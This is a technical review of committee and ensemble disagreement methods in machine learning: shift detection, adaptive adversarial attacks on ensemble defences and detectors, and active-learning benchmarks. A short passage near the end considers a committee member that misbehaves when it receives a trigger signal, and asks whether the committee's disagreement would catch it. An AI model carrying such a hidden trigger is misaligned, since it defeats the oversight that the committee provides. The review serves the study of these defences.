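Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler variant of the algorithm on handwritten letters. Their adversary found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies, imperceptibly changing a single pixel in each. SelectiveNet, an existing network that can abstain, rejected 21% of ordinary letters and only 24% of a test set in which half the images were such copies. A classifier trained to distinguish the training images from the test batch could reject most of the copies and few ordinary letters. This supports using unlabelled test inputs, but the experiment did not search for rival letter classifiers.

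Later theorists tried to do without the exact optimizer. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan let the learner run a test on its labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new distribution. If the data pass, the learner must output a classifier that is accurate on the new distribution. If they fail, it may decline the whole batch, but it must usually accept when the inputs have not shifted. They found efficient algorithms for several natural classes in many dimensions, but proved that for some classes, including convex sets, the task is harder than ordinary learning. Their *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) describes matching the running times of ordinary learning as the best case. None of these algorithms applies to the networks that engineers train, whose error nobody can minimize exactly.

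### Training a second network to differ

Neural versions replace the exact search with gradient descent. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduces one called D-BAT, short for "diversity by disagreement training". D-BAT trains the first network normally. The second network also has to fit the labels, but is penalised for agreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. If both networks give a red circle a 90% chance of "yes", that probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network changes to 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20.

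Their theorem covers the colour-and-shape example. If the first network uses only colour, and the unlabelled data contain the missing combinations equally often, the second network that minimizes the objective uses only shape. In two of their experiments, each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a second picture. Either half predicted the label in training, but in the test images the digit was random and only the second picture predicted it. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital. The table gives accuracy for ordinary training and for the better of the two D-BAT networks.

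| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The method works best when the unlabelled data come from the distribution on which the network will be used. If the committee must be used before any such data are available, it has to be trained on substitute data, which may not contain the right combinations. On the vehicle task, where the substitute pictures showed animals and other objects, most of the benefit disappeared. The figures also assume that someone can pick the better network. On the first two tasks, labels for familiar images can't show which network is better, because both networks fit them.

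Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) made that choice part of DivDis, the method they introduce in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They train one network with several output heads that share most of their weights. They push the heads' predictions on unlabelled data towards statistical independence rather than contradiction, because a head that always contradicts the colour head still depends only on colour. If all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, a shape head agrees with the colour head on half of them, and neither answer helps predict the other. The learner then requests labels for the inputs on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right.

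In Lee and colleagues' hardest bird task, every waterbird in the training photographs appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Letting that ensemble query labels and keep its better member raised this only to 36.0%, because both members had learned the background. DivDis reached 82.4%. Querying adds little when no member has the right hypothesis, and nearly all of DivDis's gain here came from searching for a different one.

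Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on one language task, MultiNLI, in which a network judges how one sentence relates to another. On this task and two image tasks, each with a feature that perfectly predicted the training labels, DivDis beat earlier methods by up to 35 percentage points in accuracy on the worst group. The earlier methods were not designed for such an extreme case.

Training committees to disagree can also reduce accuracy or achieve little. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained committees of four on five CIFAR10 classes, D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for an ordinary ensemble, but D-BAT made far fewer confident predictions on images of unfamiliar classes. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis reached only 55.0% accuracy in the worst group. Competing methods reached 64% to 81% when group labels were used to choose their settings, but at most 41%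 without them.

### Networks that can contradict anything

A flexible enough network can fit the training labels and still contradict almost any prediction on new data. Suppose the new pictures in the colour-and-shape example all have a slight yellow tint. The second network can then follow colour on untinted pictures and reverse its answer on tinted ones. It fully satisfies the objective without learning shape, and it contradicts the first network even on tinted red squares. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a different feature.

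Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, deal with this by measuring how much harder it is to disagree on familiar data than on new data. Their test, Detectron, adapts Rejectron to neural networks and decision trees. It trains up to five classifiers in sequence, each to disagree with the original on the new inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with it. With 50 new inputs, each counts 1/51 as much as a training example, so disagreeing on all 50 counts less than classifying one more training example correctly. They then repeat the procedure on fresh samples of familiar data, and report a shift only if the classifiers disagree with the original on more of the new inputs than they did in 95% of the familiar samples.

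This comparison resembles Kosoy's, but uses success at disagreeing instead of training time or weight size. The table shows how often each method detected a real shift at a 5% false alarm rate. CIFAR10.1 is a newer collection of photographs in the CIFAR10 classes, and the heart data come from several countries' health systems. Some versions use the entropy of the committee's average prediction instead of the rate of disagreement.

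| Method | CIFAR10.1: 10 inputs | 50 inputs | Camelyon17: 10 inputs | 50 inputs | Heart disease: 10 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

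On the tissue images, disagreement within an ordinary ensemble detected the shift at a rate barely above the false-alarm rate, while models trained to disagree detected it from ten images. The heart disease comparison is less direct because Detectron used boosted decision trees and the ordinary ensembles used small neural networks. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, a 2025 paper, still favours Detectron for samples of fewer than 100 inputs.

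The test's result depends on when training stops. In one experiment on CIFAR10 images, the gap in disagreement between new and familiar data peaked after about 50 batches of training. With much longer training, the rival classifiers disagreed with the original on nearly everything in both sets, and the gap shrank. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training when accuracy on held-out familiar data falls by more than 5%. Detectron also tests a batch as a whole. A significant result can show that the original classifier needs checking, but not how many of its answers are wrong.

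### Bounding the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used a rival to estimate how bad the damage could be. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their rate of disagreement on the new data minus their rate on the training distribution. If one of the two is the true labelling rule, disagreement with it is simply error, so

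error on new data = error on familiar data + discrepancy from the true rule.

The true rule is unknown, so the method trains a critic to maximize the discrepancy, meaning how much more often the critic disagrees with the classifier on new inputs than on familiar ones. The method relies on the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's, because the critic is trained to maximize it and the true rule is not. If the classifier errs on 5% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those and 30% of the new ones, the estimated limit on the classifier's error on new inputs is 5 + 28 = 33%. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and 99% confidence, an allowance for sampling error adds 3.4 points.

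The critic is a linear classifier that takes the network's internal features or its final class scores as input. This greatly limits its ability to disagree with the network everywhere and makes the search easier. Across 11 image datasets, critics based on the class scores gave a valid limit for 98.9% of the shifts. The best competing method predicted an error at least as high as the true one only 30% of the time, and average confidence did so 12% of the time. The limit is cautious, however, and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about seven for the most accurate competitor.

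The title includes the word "almost" because the bound depends on an assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The theorem is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the assumption, which comes mainly from shifts in existing datasets. The bound also limits only the average error and doesn't identify which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

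### Rivals that the search misses

Finding a rival network that plausibly fits the data is good evidence that the labels leave a question open, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that they settle it, unless the search is exact. Rosenfeld and Garg found that earlier training objectives, including D-BAT's, were poor at producing disagreement when there are more than two classes. Suppose the first network is certain that an image shows a cat, and the second gives "cat" 11% and each of nine other classes slightly less than 10%. D-BAT's penalty is then only 0.12, close to its minimum of zero, although "cat" is still the second network's top answer. Rosenfeld and Garg designed an objective without this flaw, and it found rivals that disagreed more.

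A better objective can't recover information missing from the critic's input. If a network has learned colour and its features contain no information about shape, no linear critic on those features can represent the shape rule. Rosenfeld and Garg found a similar problem in networks trained to make familiar and new data look alike internally. This training suppresses the differences a critic needs, and the share of valid limits based on class scores fell from 98.9% to 75%.

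## Tests with inputs chosen to defeat the ensemble

Rosenfeld and Garg's critic searches for a classifier that exposes errors on a given set of inputs. An opponent can instead take the classifiers as given and search for an input on which they all fail. The worst-case bounds for a finite committee cover inputs chosen this way, whereas test-set accuracy is an average over inputs that were not chosen to cause errors. But the bounds only compare the committee with its best member, so they offer little protection if the opponent can fool every member at once.

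### Adversarial examples and adaptive tests

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong although it differs only slightly from a natural input the classifier gets right. For colour photographs, a common rule lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the classifier still gets right when an opponent may alter each one within the limit. Other studies set no limit and report how much distortion the opponent needed, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

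The result of such a test depends on what the opponent knows. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found a Bayesian network much more robust than an ordinary one, but they used images altered to fool an ordinary network. An adaptive test is harder to pass. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as one in which the opponent designs the attack after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. Even then, a defence can look strong only because the search for adversarial examples was too weak, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

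### Detectors based on disagreement

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Their first case closely resembles a committee that queries when its members disagree. A network classifies an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and the system flags the image if the three outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.7% detection accuracy on handwritten digits against an opponent unaware of the defence. He and colleagues, who designed their attack with knowledge of the defence, evaded it on every image they tried. On CIFAR10, the altered images produced less disagreement on average than the originals (a score of 0.168 compared with 0.225).

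Their second case was a committee of 21 digit classifiers, one trained on all ten digits and the others on subsets, which treated disagreement as a warning. The opponent again succeeded on every image. The general classifier and every specialist trained on the chosen wrong digit all voted for it, so a committee that queried on disagreement among them would not have queried. The opponent needed 81% more distortion than for a single network, but the changes remained small. In the third case, three unrelated detectors monitored one network, and any of them could flag an input. This increased the necessary distortion on CIFAR10 from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible.

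Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors from seven papers. The only one they considered "not completely broken" measured disagreement between 30 dropout draws from the same network. It caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered CIFAR10 images when the attack was not designed to evade it. Their first attack that took the detector into account evaded it 40% of the time, and a revised one succeeded 98% of the time. Evading the detector raised the necessary distortion from 2.05 to 3.68 on digits, where people might start to notice it, and about fivefold on CIFAR10, where they would not.

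### Ensembles designed for robustness

By 2020, most designers were running their own tests of their defences against informed opponents. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Three were ensembles. In the first, each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the class, and the pattern of answers identifies the class. The second trains its members to differ in how they rank the wrong classes. The third takes a majority vote of three networks that store numbers with different precision. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR10, with the largest permitted change to a pixel value in brackets.

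| Ensemble | Original test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 57% (0.031) | under 5% (0.031) |
| Different rankings | 48% (0.01) | 0% (0.01) |
| Different precision | 13.5% (0.1) | 1.5% (0.031) |

The later test of the third ensemble allowed much smaller changes and still found far lower accuracy. All these figures concern the ensemble's answer, not its disagreement. Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise to determine whether the first ensemble would be more robust if it answered only when all its networks agreed. Philippon and Gagné (2023) later reported in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that ensembles of that kind can be more robust than ordinary ensembles, and that adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) helps further. But they note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to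 adaptive attacks.

More recently, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built the committee inside one network. They gave the network each image at four resolutions and used predictions from several of its internal layers. They pointed out that one badly fooled member can dominate an average, so they combined the predictions with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR10 and 48% on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under the 8-step limit and a standard set of attacks.

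In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the published code. Its accuracy was 62% in one test and 48% in another under standard attacks, but fell to 11% and 14% under attacks adapted to the defence. These figures correct an error in the first evaluation, which had permitted changes up to 20 times too large. Fort had identified the error in January 2025 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He argued that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when the limit is enforced.

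The corrected results are consistent with some robustness, but much less than originally claimed. They come from 100 test images per dataset, so the 95% confidence interval for the 11% runs from roughly 6% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the versions that also use adversarial training because those models were not public. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claim 78% and 51% for those versions.

### Bayesian averaging in theory and in tests

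An exact Bayesian average might resist these attacks for two main reasons. First, altered images may lie away from the surface formed by natural images, in regions where the posterior should be uncertain, though this would help only if uncertainty rises even for changes too small for people to see. Second, Carbone and colleagues and Bortolussi and colleagues showed theoretically that, with unlimited data, the slope of the loss averaged over the posterior is zero at natural images, so it gives no direction to a search that follows the slope.

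A linear model shows how averaging can cancel slopes. Each posterior draw gives random weights, with mean zero, to inputs that never varied in training, such as the corner pixels of handwritten digits. If there are 100 such inputs, their weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and an opponent can move each input by up to 0.3 in either direction, the output of a single draw can shift by about 2.4. The average of 100 draws can shift by only about 0.24, and the exact posterior average can't shift at all. This cancellation requires an exact posterior and many draws. In a nonlinear network, even a zero slope at the image doesn't limit how much the output changes a short distance away.

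Experiments had seemed to confirm the theory. Networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) reportedly kept 97.0% robust accuracy on digits, and mean-field networks 93.8%. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found code errors that had kept the attack from using informative gradients. After they fixed the errors, robust accuracy was 2.2% for the HMC networks and 0.07% for the mean-field networks. They don't dispute the theory, but they don't think it explains how these networks behave.

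They then trained their own networks and tested whether uncertainty could at least detect the altered images. In a half-and-half mix of ordinary and altered images, they rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always rejects the ordinary images first 12.5%.

| Method | Accuracy on digits | Robust accuracy on digits | Detection, digits | Detection, clothing |
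|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60% | 41% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27% | 29% |
| Mean-field inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20% | 25% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | – | – |

Feng and colleagues conclude that detection failed for every method. HMC still did best on both datasets and beat random rejection on digits, which is weak evidence that a more accurate posterior helps. The score uses total uncertainty, but they found that epistemic uncertainty alone did no better.

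An opponent can also disguise unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues altered pictures of clothing to make digit classifiers more certain about them. The dropout and mean-field networks then rejected mostly real digits, and HMC did slightly worse than random rejection.

### Why one input fools several networks

Adversarial examples often transfer: an image altered to fool one network also fools another. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data. Images altered to fool the first also fooled the second 98% of the time, although this took an average distortion of 5.1, about two and a half times what a direct attack needed. He and colleagues combined three detectors, and images that evaded one also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time. The weakest detector missed nearly all the images that evaded either of the others.

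A plausible explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn to rely on the same features, including some that people ignore. Changing such a feature then pushes all their answers in the same direction. Linear classifiers show how much this matters. Suppose the same size of change would fool each of n classifiers on its own, and the correlation between any two of their weight vectors is ρ. The smallest change that fools all of them is larger by a factor of

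√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

This factor is the square root of the effective number of independent forecasters in a correlated group. With ρ = 0.25, an opponent needs a change 1.75 times as large to fool ten classifiers as to fool one, and at most twice as large however many classifiers there are. Even with ρ = 0, the factor for ten classifiers is only 3.2. Real networks are not linear, but the defences tested by He and colleagues and by Carlini and Wagner also raised the necessary distortion only modestly, by a factor of about five at most. Training members to rely on different features would help, but an opponent who can change several features at once could still fool them all.

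### Detecting and classifying

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that flagging altered images and classifying them correctly are closely related tasks. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance ε. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every version within ε/2.

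The classifier uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the altered image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. The original is one such image, so the search always has something to find. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector labels it correctly. A committee that queries when its members disagree is a detector in this sense, so the theorem applies to it.

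Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One claim was that a CIFAR10 detector had 75% robust accuracy at distance 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at distance 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. A weak test is a more likely explanation for such a claim than a breakthrough.

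An efficient detector might exist even if no efficient classifier does, because the theorem's classifier relies on a search that is intractable for neural networks. Tramèr doubts this, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classification more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. Detection also has an advantage, since the detector covers twice the distance. Among methods with proven robustness on CIFAR10, a classifier reached 39% under a limit of 4/255, and a detector reached 37% under a limit of 8/255.

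The theorem also covers only changes that a distance can measure, which excludes a sticker placed over part of a scene. It counts every rejection of an unaltered image as a failure, so a committee that queries on 60% of ordinary images can score at most 40%, even if it never gives a wrong answer. The theorem is therefore of little use for assessing systems that can tolerate frequent queries. The limits that Goldwasser and colleagues proved for Rejectron are compatible with the theorem, because their algorithm also relies on an intractable search.

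### Outside opponents and bad members

An outside opponent who chooses the input may fool all the members, including the good ones. A bad hypothesis can cause harm even on an ordinary input, but if only one member has it, the others will disagree and the minimum rule can prevent the harm. Consensus sampling tolerates hostile members for a similar reason, but its limit on harm rises if an opponent finds a prompt that makes the safe models riskier.

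Low robust accuracy shows that the members can agree on a wrong answer for inputs very close to ordinary ones. It doesn't show how often they make the same mistake when nobody is searching for one, because adversarial examples may be very rare among natural inputs. It also isn't evidence that a committee would miss a bad member.

The two threats can also occur together, if a member has learned to misbehave in response to a certain signal and an outsider supplies that signal. The committee would query if other members ignored the signal and therefore disagreed, but not if every member had learned the same response from shared training data.

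## Benchmark comparisons of ensemble-based querying with random sampling

Most applications of query by committee aim to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, and they involve no opponent. The theorems that guarantee large savings require exact draws from the version space, so they don't cover trained networks. Researchers have therefore compared neural committees with the simplest alternative, labeling inputs chosen at random.

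### The standard experiment

The experimenter hides most of the labels in a dataset and trains a network or committee on the small set that remains labelled. The network or committee scores the unlabelled inputs, and the experimenter reveals the labels for the batch with the highest scores, retrains on all the labels so far, and repeats the process until the labelling budget runs out. Measuring accuracy on separate test inputs after each round gives a learning curve, and a second run with randomly chosen batches gives a baseline curve. The benefit of querying is either the number of labels saved at a given accuracy or the accuracy gained for a given number of labels.

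The simplest scores are based on vote counts. Vote entropy is the sum of −v ln v over the classes, where v is the share of members that chose each class. For a committee of five, it is zero when all agree, 0.50 nats when they split four to one, and 0.67 nats when they split three to two. The variation ratio is the share of members that did not choose the most popular class, which is 0.2 and 0.4 for the same splits.

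Neither score takes into account how confident the members are, but the mutual information between the label and the network's weights does. This is the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty that Young used, usually called BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". If four members give "cat" a probability of 0.6 and the fifth gives it 0.4, the score is 0.013 nats. If they give it 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the votes still split four to one, but the score is 0.45. If the members were exact posterior draws, the score would estimate how much information the label is expected to provide about which hypothesis is true.

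### Early successes

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, formed a committee from dropout draws of one network. They started with 20 labelled images of handwritten digits, added ten per round, and averaged the results over three repetitions. BALD needed 335 labels to reach a 5% error rate, compared with 835 for random selection.

Disagreement among the draws may not explain why fewer labels were needed. The best score, which needed only 295 labels, was one minus the highest average probability. This score is high whenever the network is unsure, even if the draws agree. The standard deviation of the draws' probabilities, which does measure disagreement, needed 695.

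A year later, Beluch, Genewein and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks in *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification*. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR10, averaged over five repetitions, and its average accuracy gain over random selection across the whole run.

| Method | Chosen labels | Random labels | Saving | Average gain |
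|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, variation ratio | 7,053 | 9,613 | 27% | 3.2 points |
| Dropout, variation ratio | 9,888 | 13,248 | 25% | 2.2 points |
| Single network, entropy | 9,959 | 13,300 | 25% | 2.3 points |

The ensemble needed the fewest labels, but much of its advantage came from averaging five networks' predictions. Even when its training images were chosen at random, it reached 85% with fewer labels than a single network that selected its own images. Selecting by disagreement saved about the same share of labels as selecting by one network's uncertainty. The ensemble's selections also had some value apart from the averaging. In a test with a smaller architecture, a dropout network trained on the images the ensemble had selected did almost as well as the ensemble.

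On ImageNet, the ensemble reached 49.4% accuracy with 280,000 labels, compared with 47.0% for random selection, although the last round was run only once. The most striking result came from retinal photographs, about 19% of which showed diabetic eye disease that needed referral. After 21,000 labels, the ensemble had found 75% of the diseased images in the pool, compared with 31% for random selection.

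### Stronger random baselines

These gains depended partly on how well the networks were trained. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) compared several methods, including a committee of five networks, on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. They ran the committee twice and the single-network methods three times. Without data augmentation (adding flipped, cropped or distorted copies of the images to the training data), every method beat random selection on CIFAR10, the best by 3.2 percentage points. Up-to-date augmentation raised accuracy for all the methods and left them within 0.4 points of one another.

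With small budgets, starting from 250 labels on CIFAR10 and 500 on CIFAR100, only the committee beat random selection under ordinary training, and only marginally. Semi-supervised training, in which the network also learns from the unlabelled pool, improved accuracy far more than querying did. With 5,000 randomly selected labels, it was almost as accurate as ordinary training with 20,000 labels selected by querying. When Mittal and colleagues combined semi-supervised training with querying at small budgets, no querying method beat random selection.

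Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on the same two datasets with 25 training runs per method, five from each of five starting sets. No method, including a committee of five, differed significantly from random selection. A further test on CIFAR100 covered nine combinations of three label budgets and three validation set sizes. The committee's average accuracy was higher than random selection's in three combinations, lower in four and equal in two.

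A lack of statistical significance does not rule out a small gain. The standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2.5 points. If it was 2 and the runs were independent, even a single comparison of two 25-run averages would be uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction. Better training had a much larger effect than this. With augmentation and averaging the network's weights over training, training on a random 20% of CIFAR10 gave 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for a random 40% without them.

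Part of the conflict with Beluch and colleagues comes from test design. Both later studies used the ensemble only to choose which examples to label and then measured the accuracy of a single network, which removes the benefit of averaging. This is the right way to judge the choice of examples, but it understates the total benefit for someone who will use the ensemble for prediction anyway.

### More datasets and more repetitions

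CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 have the same number of images in each class, which favours random selection. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, added three unbalanced datasets: a version of CIFAR10 with some rare classes, photographs of skin lesions, and traffic images. They ran three repetitions at each of three budgets. Their committee was 50 dropout draws scored with BALD, so the results don't directly measure deep ensembles.

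Querying generally helped more on the unbalanced datasets. Half of the traffic images show cars and only 0.3% show non-motorized vehicles other than bicycles, so a random batch of 1,100 contains about 550 cars and four of these vehicles. The accuracy measure weighted every class equally, so a method that found more of the rare vehicles had a clear advantage. The retina result of Beluch and colleagues probably has a similar explanation. Munjal and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested imbalance on CIFAR100, but they describe only the starting set as unbalanced. If the pool was still balanced, random selection alone would have corrected the imbalance.

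BALD also did worse than random selection in some settings, including on the traffic images when the network had been pretrained on unlabelled data. Lüth and colleagues note that nobody could have predicted this failure from the development datasets. They call the underlying problem the validation paradox. Finding the best query method for a new task would require labelling a separate set of inputs for each method, which defeats the purpose of saving labels.

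*A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to text and tabular data, with 50 runs per experiment. It ranked 13 methods by average accuracy along the learning curve. The table compares BALD's rank (lower is better) with those of random selection and margin sampling, which uses one network and picks inputs whose two most probable classes have the closest probabilities.

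| Dataset | BALD | Margin | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice (table) | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| DNA (table) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| USPS (table) | 6.4 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR10 (images) | 13.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| FashionMNIST (images) | 8.4 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| TopV2 (text) | 8.6 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| News (text) | 7.7 | 4.5 | 8.3 |

BALD beat random selection on five of the seven datasets, though only narrowly on the two text datasets, and it came last on CIFAR10. Margin sampling, which doesn't use a committee, beat random selection on all seven. Ranks don't show the size of these differences. None of the 13 methods was a deep ensemble.

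Werner and colleagues also showed that results from a few repetitions can mislead. They ran margin sampling 100 times on the Splice data, where it beats random selection on average. In some groups of three or five runs drawn from those 100, it looked worse than random. Several of the earlier studies used only two or three repetitions, which is too few to settle small differences in either direction.

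Pretraining may change the results. Lüth and colleagues found that pretraining on unlabelled images raised accuracy on every dataset but generally reduced the gain from querying. When Werner and colleagues used fixed, pretrained features, BALD's average rank was 8.3, worse than random selection at 7.6 and margin sampling at 4.7. These were small networks, pretrained on images or measurements from the same dataset. Lüth and colleagues left the effect of large general-purpose models such as CLIP to future research.

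### How querying does worse than random selection

One cause is a lack of starting labels, known as the cold start problem. A committee trained on a few dozen examples has little basis for its predictions, so its disagreements may reflect random starting weights more than uncertainty that the labels leave unresolved. Lüth and colleagues found this problem less common than earlier studies had reported. With well-tuned networks trained from scratch, only the single-network entropy score failed this way. After pretraining, BALD also failed on CIFAR100 and the traffic images.

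Large batches cause a different failure. Suppose the pool contains ten copies of a trick coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. Each copy has a score of 0.69 nats, so a method that adds up individual scores values the batch at 6.9 nats. But the first label reveals the other nine, so they add no information. *BatchBALD* (2019) avoids this by calculating how much information the labels in a batch give jointly. On handwritten digits, ordinary BALD became much worse as the batch size increased from one to 40, while BatchBALD did as well with batches of ten as with batches of five. Lüth and colleagues similarly found that BALD did worse than random selection on CIFAR100 when requesting 500 labels at a time, but about as well when requesting 50. Munjal and colleagues requested thousands at a time, which may have put their committee at a disadvantage.

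Some inputs attract queries even though their labels don't help the classifier. Werner and colleagues built an artificial dataset called Honeypot, with two easily separated clusters and a noisy region where a classifier would probably put the boundary between them. BALD and the single-network uncertainty scores all did poorly on it. In principle, mutual information should ignore pure noise, as it does for a fair coin, but networks trained on a few noisy labels can fit the noise in different ways, and their disagreement then leads to more queries in the same region.

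Even with correct labels, inputs near the boundary can be poor examples when there are many features and few labels. Suppose inputs have 1,000 features, and only the first is related to the label. That feature is 2 for a typical "yes" and −2 for a typical "no", but only 0.2 or −0.2 near the boundary. The other features are random noise with standard deviation 1. A simple learner adds up the "yes" examples, subtracts the "no" examples, and uses the result as its weights. With 100 typical examples, it classifies about 90% of typical inputs correctly. With 100 examples from near the boundary, it classifies only 55% correctly, because the first feature's weight is a tenth as large while the noise in the other weights is the same. With ten features instead of 1,000, the boundary examples would give 91%. Neural networks learn differently, but they too can have far more weights than labels.

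Labels chosen using one model may be useful only for that model. Werner and colleagues cite earlier findings, by Lowell and colleagues among others, that such labels transfer poorly to other architectures and even to the same architecture with new starting weights. This matters because a labelled dataset often remains in use after the network that selected it has been replaced. Munjal and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR10 by training two other architectures on labels a committee had chosen. In 15 comparisons with random labels, accuracy was higher five times, lower nine times and equal once, and no difference exceeded one point. But the committee had no advantage on the original architecture either, so the test could not show whether an advantage would be lost in transfer.

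### Replies from defenders of querying

Many of these failures have remedies. BADGE, a method that Lüth and colleagues tested, represents each input by the change its predicted label would make to the network, then picks a varied batch of inputs with large changes. It never did worse than random selection in their experiments, though Honeypot reduced its performance too. They conclude that querying is worth considering when labels are expensive, or when rare classes matter more than their frequency suggests. But BADGE relies on one network's uncertainty and the variety of the batch, so its success is not evidence for committees.

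Others blame the quality of the uncertainty estimates. *A Simple Yet Powerful Deep Active Learning With Snapshots Ensembles* argues that selecting by uncertainty works well for large-scale image classification, but that researchers often overlook how they estimate the uncertainty. Beluch and colleagues' finding that ensembles chose better images than dropout supports this view. It also means that BALD's poor results with dropout don't show how well it would work with a better committee.

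Another option is to change what the score measures. BALD scores an input by the mutual information between its label and the network's weights, so an input can score highly even if its label is informative only about inputs the network will never receive in use. A prediction-focused score instead estimates how much a label would reveal about the answers to typical test inputs. Suppose half the pool consists of obscure symbols that never occur in use, each with its own unknown answer. BALD would select many of them for labeling, while an accurate prediction-focused score would be zero for all of them. Such a score requires a sample of the inputs expected in use, and a rare but dangerous input missing from that sample would score low.

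The case that unlabelled data make querying unnecessary is also weaker than it first appeared. Lüth and colleagues found that semi-supervised training helped considerably on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, but not on the more complex datasets, where querying did help. Semi-supervised training also took about 80 times as long as ordinary training. Mittal and colleagues themselves found that the best combination of semi-supervised training and querying beat semi-supervised training alone by 0.7 points on CIFAR10 with large budgets. The same combination struggled to match random selection on CIFAR100, however.

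Werner and colleagues showed that better choices of labels exist by building an oracle that, at each step, tries 20 random inputs and adds the one that most improves test accuracy. It beat the best practical method on each dataset by about 5% on average. Since the oracle uses the test labels, part of its lead may come from fitting the test set.

### Average accuracy and rare errors

Even a large and consistent gain over random selection would not give a committee the kind of guarantee that the asking imitator has. The benchmark experiments fix the number of queries in advance and then measure how often the trained classifier is right. The classifier answers every test input without asking for help, so the results don't show how many queries it would need to avoid a harmful error.

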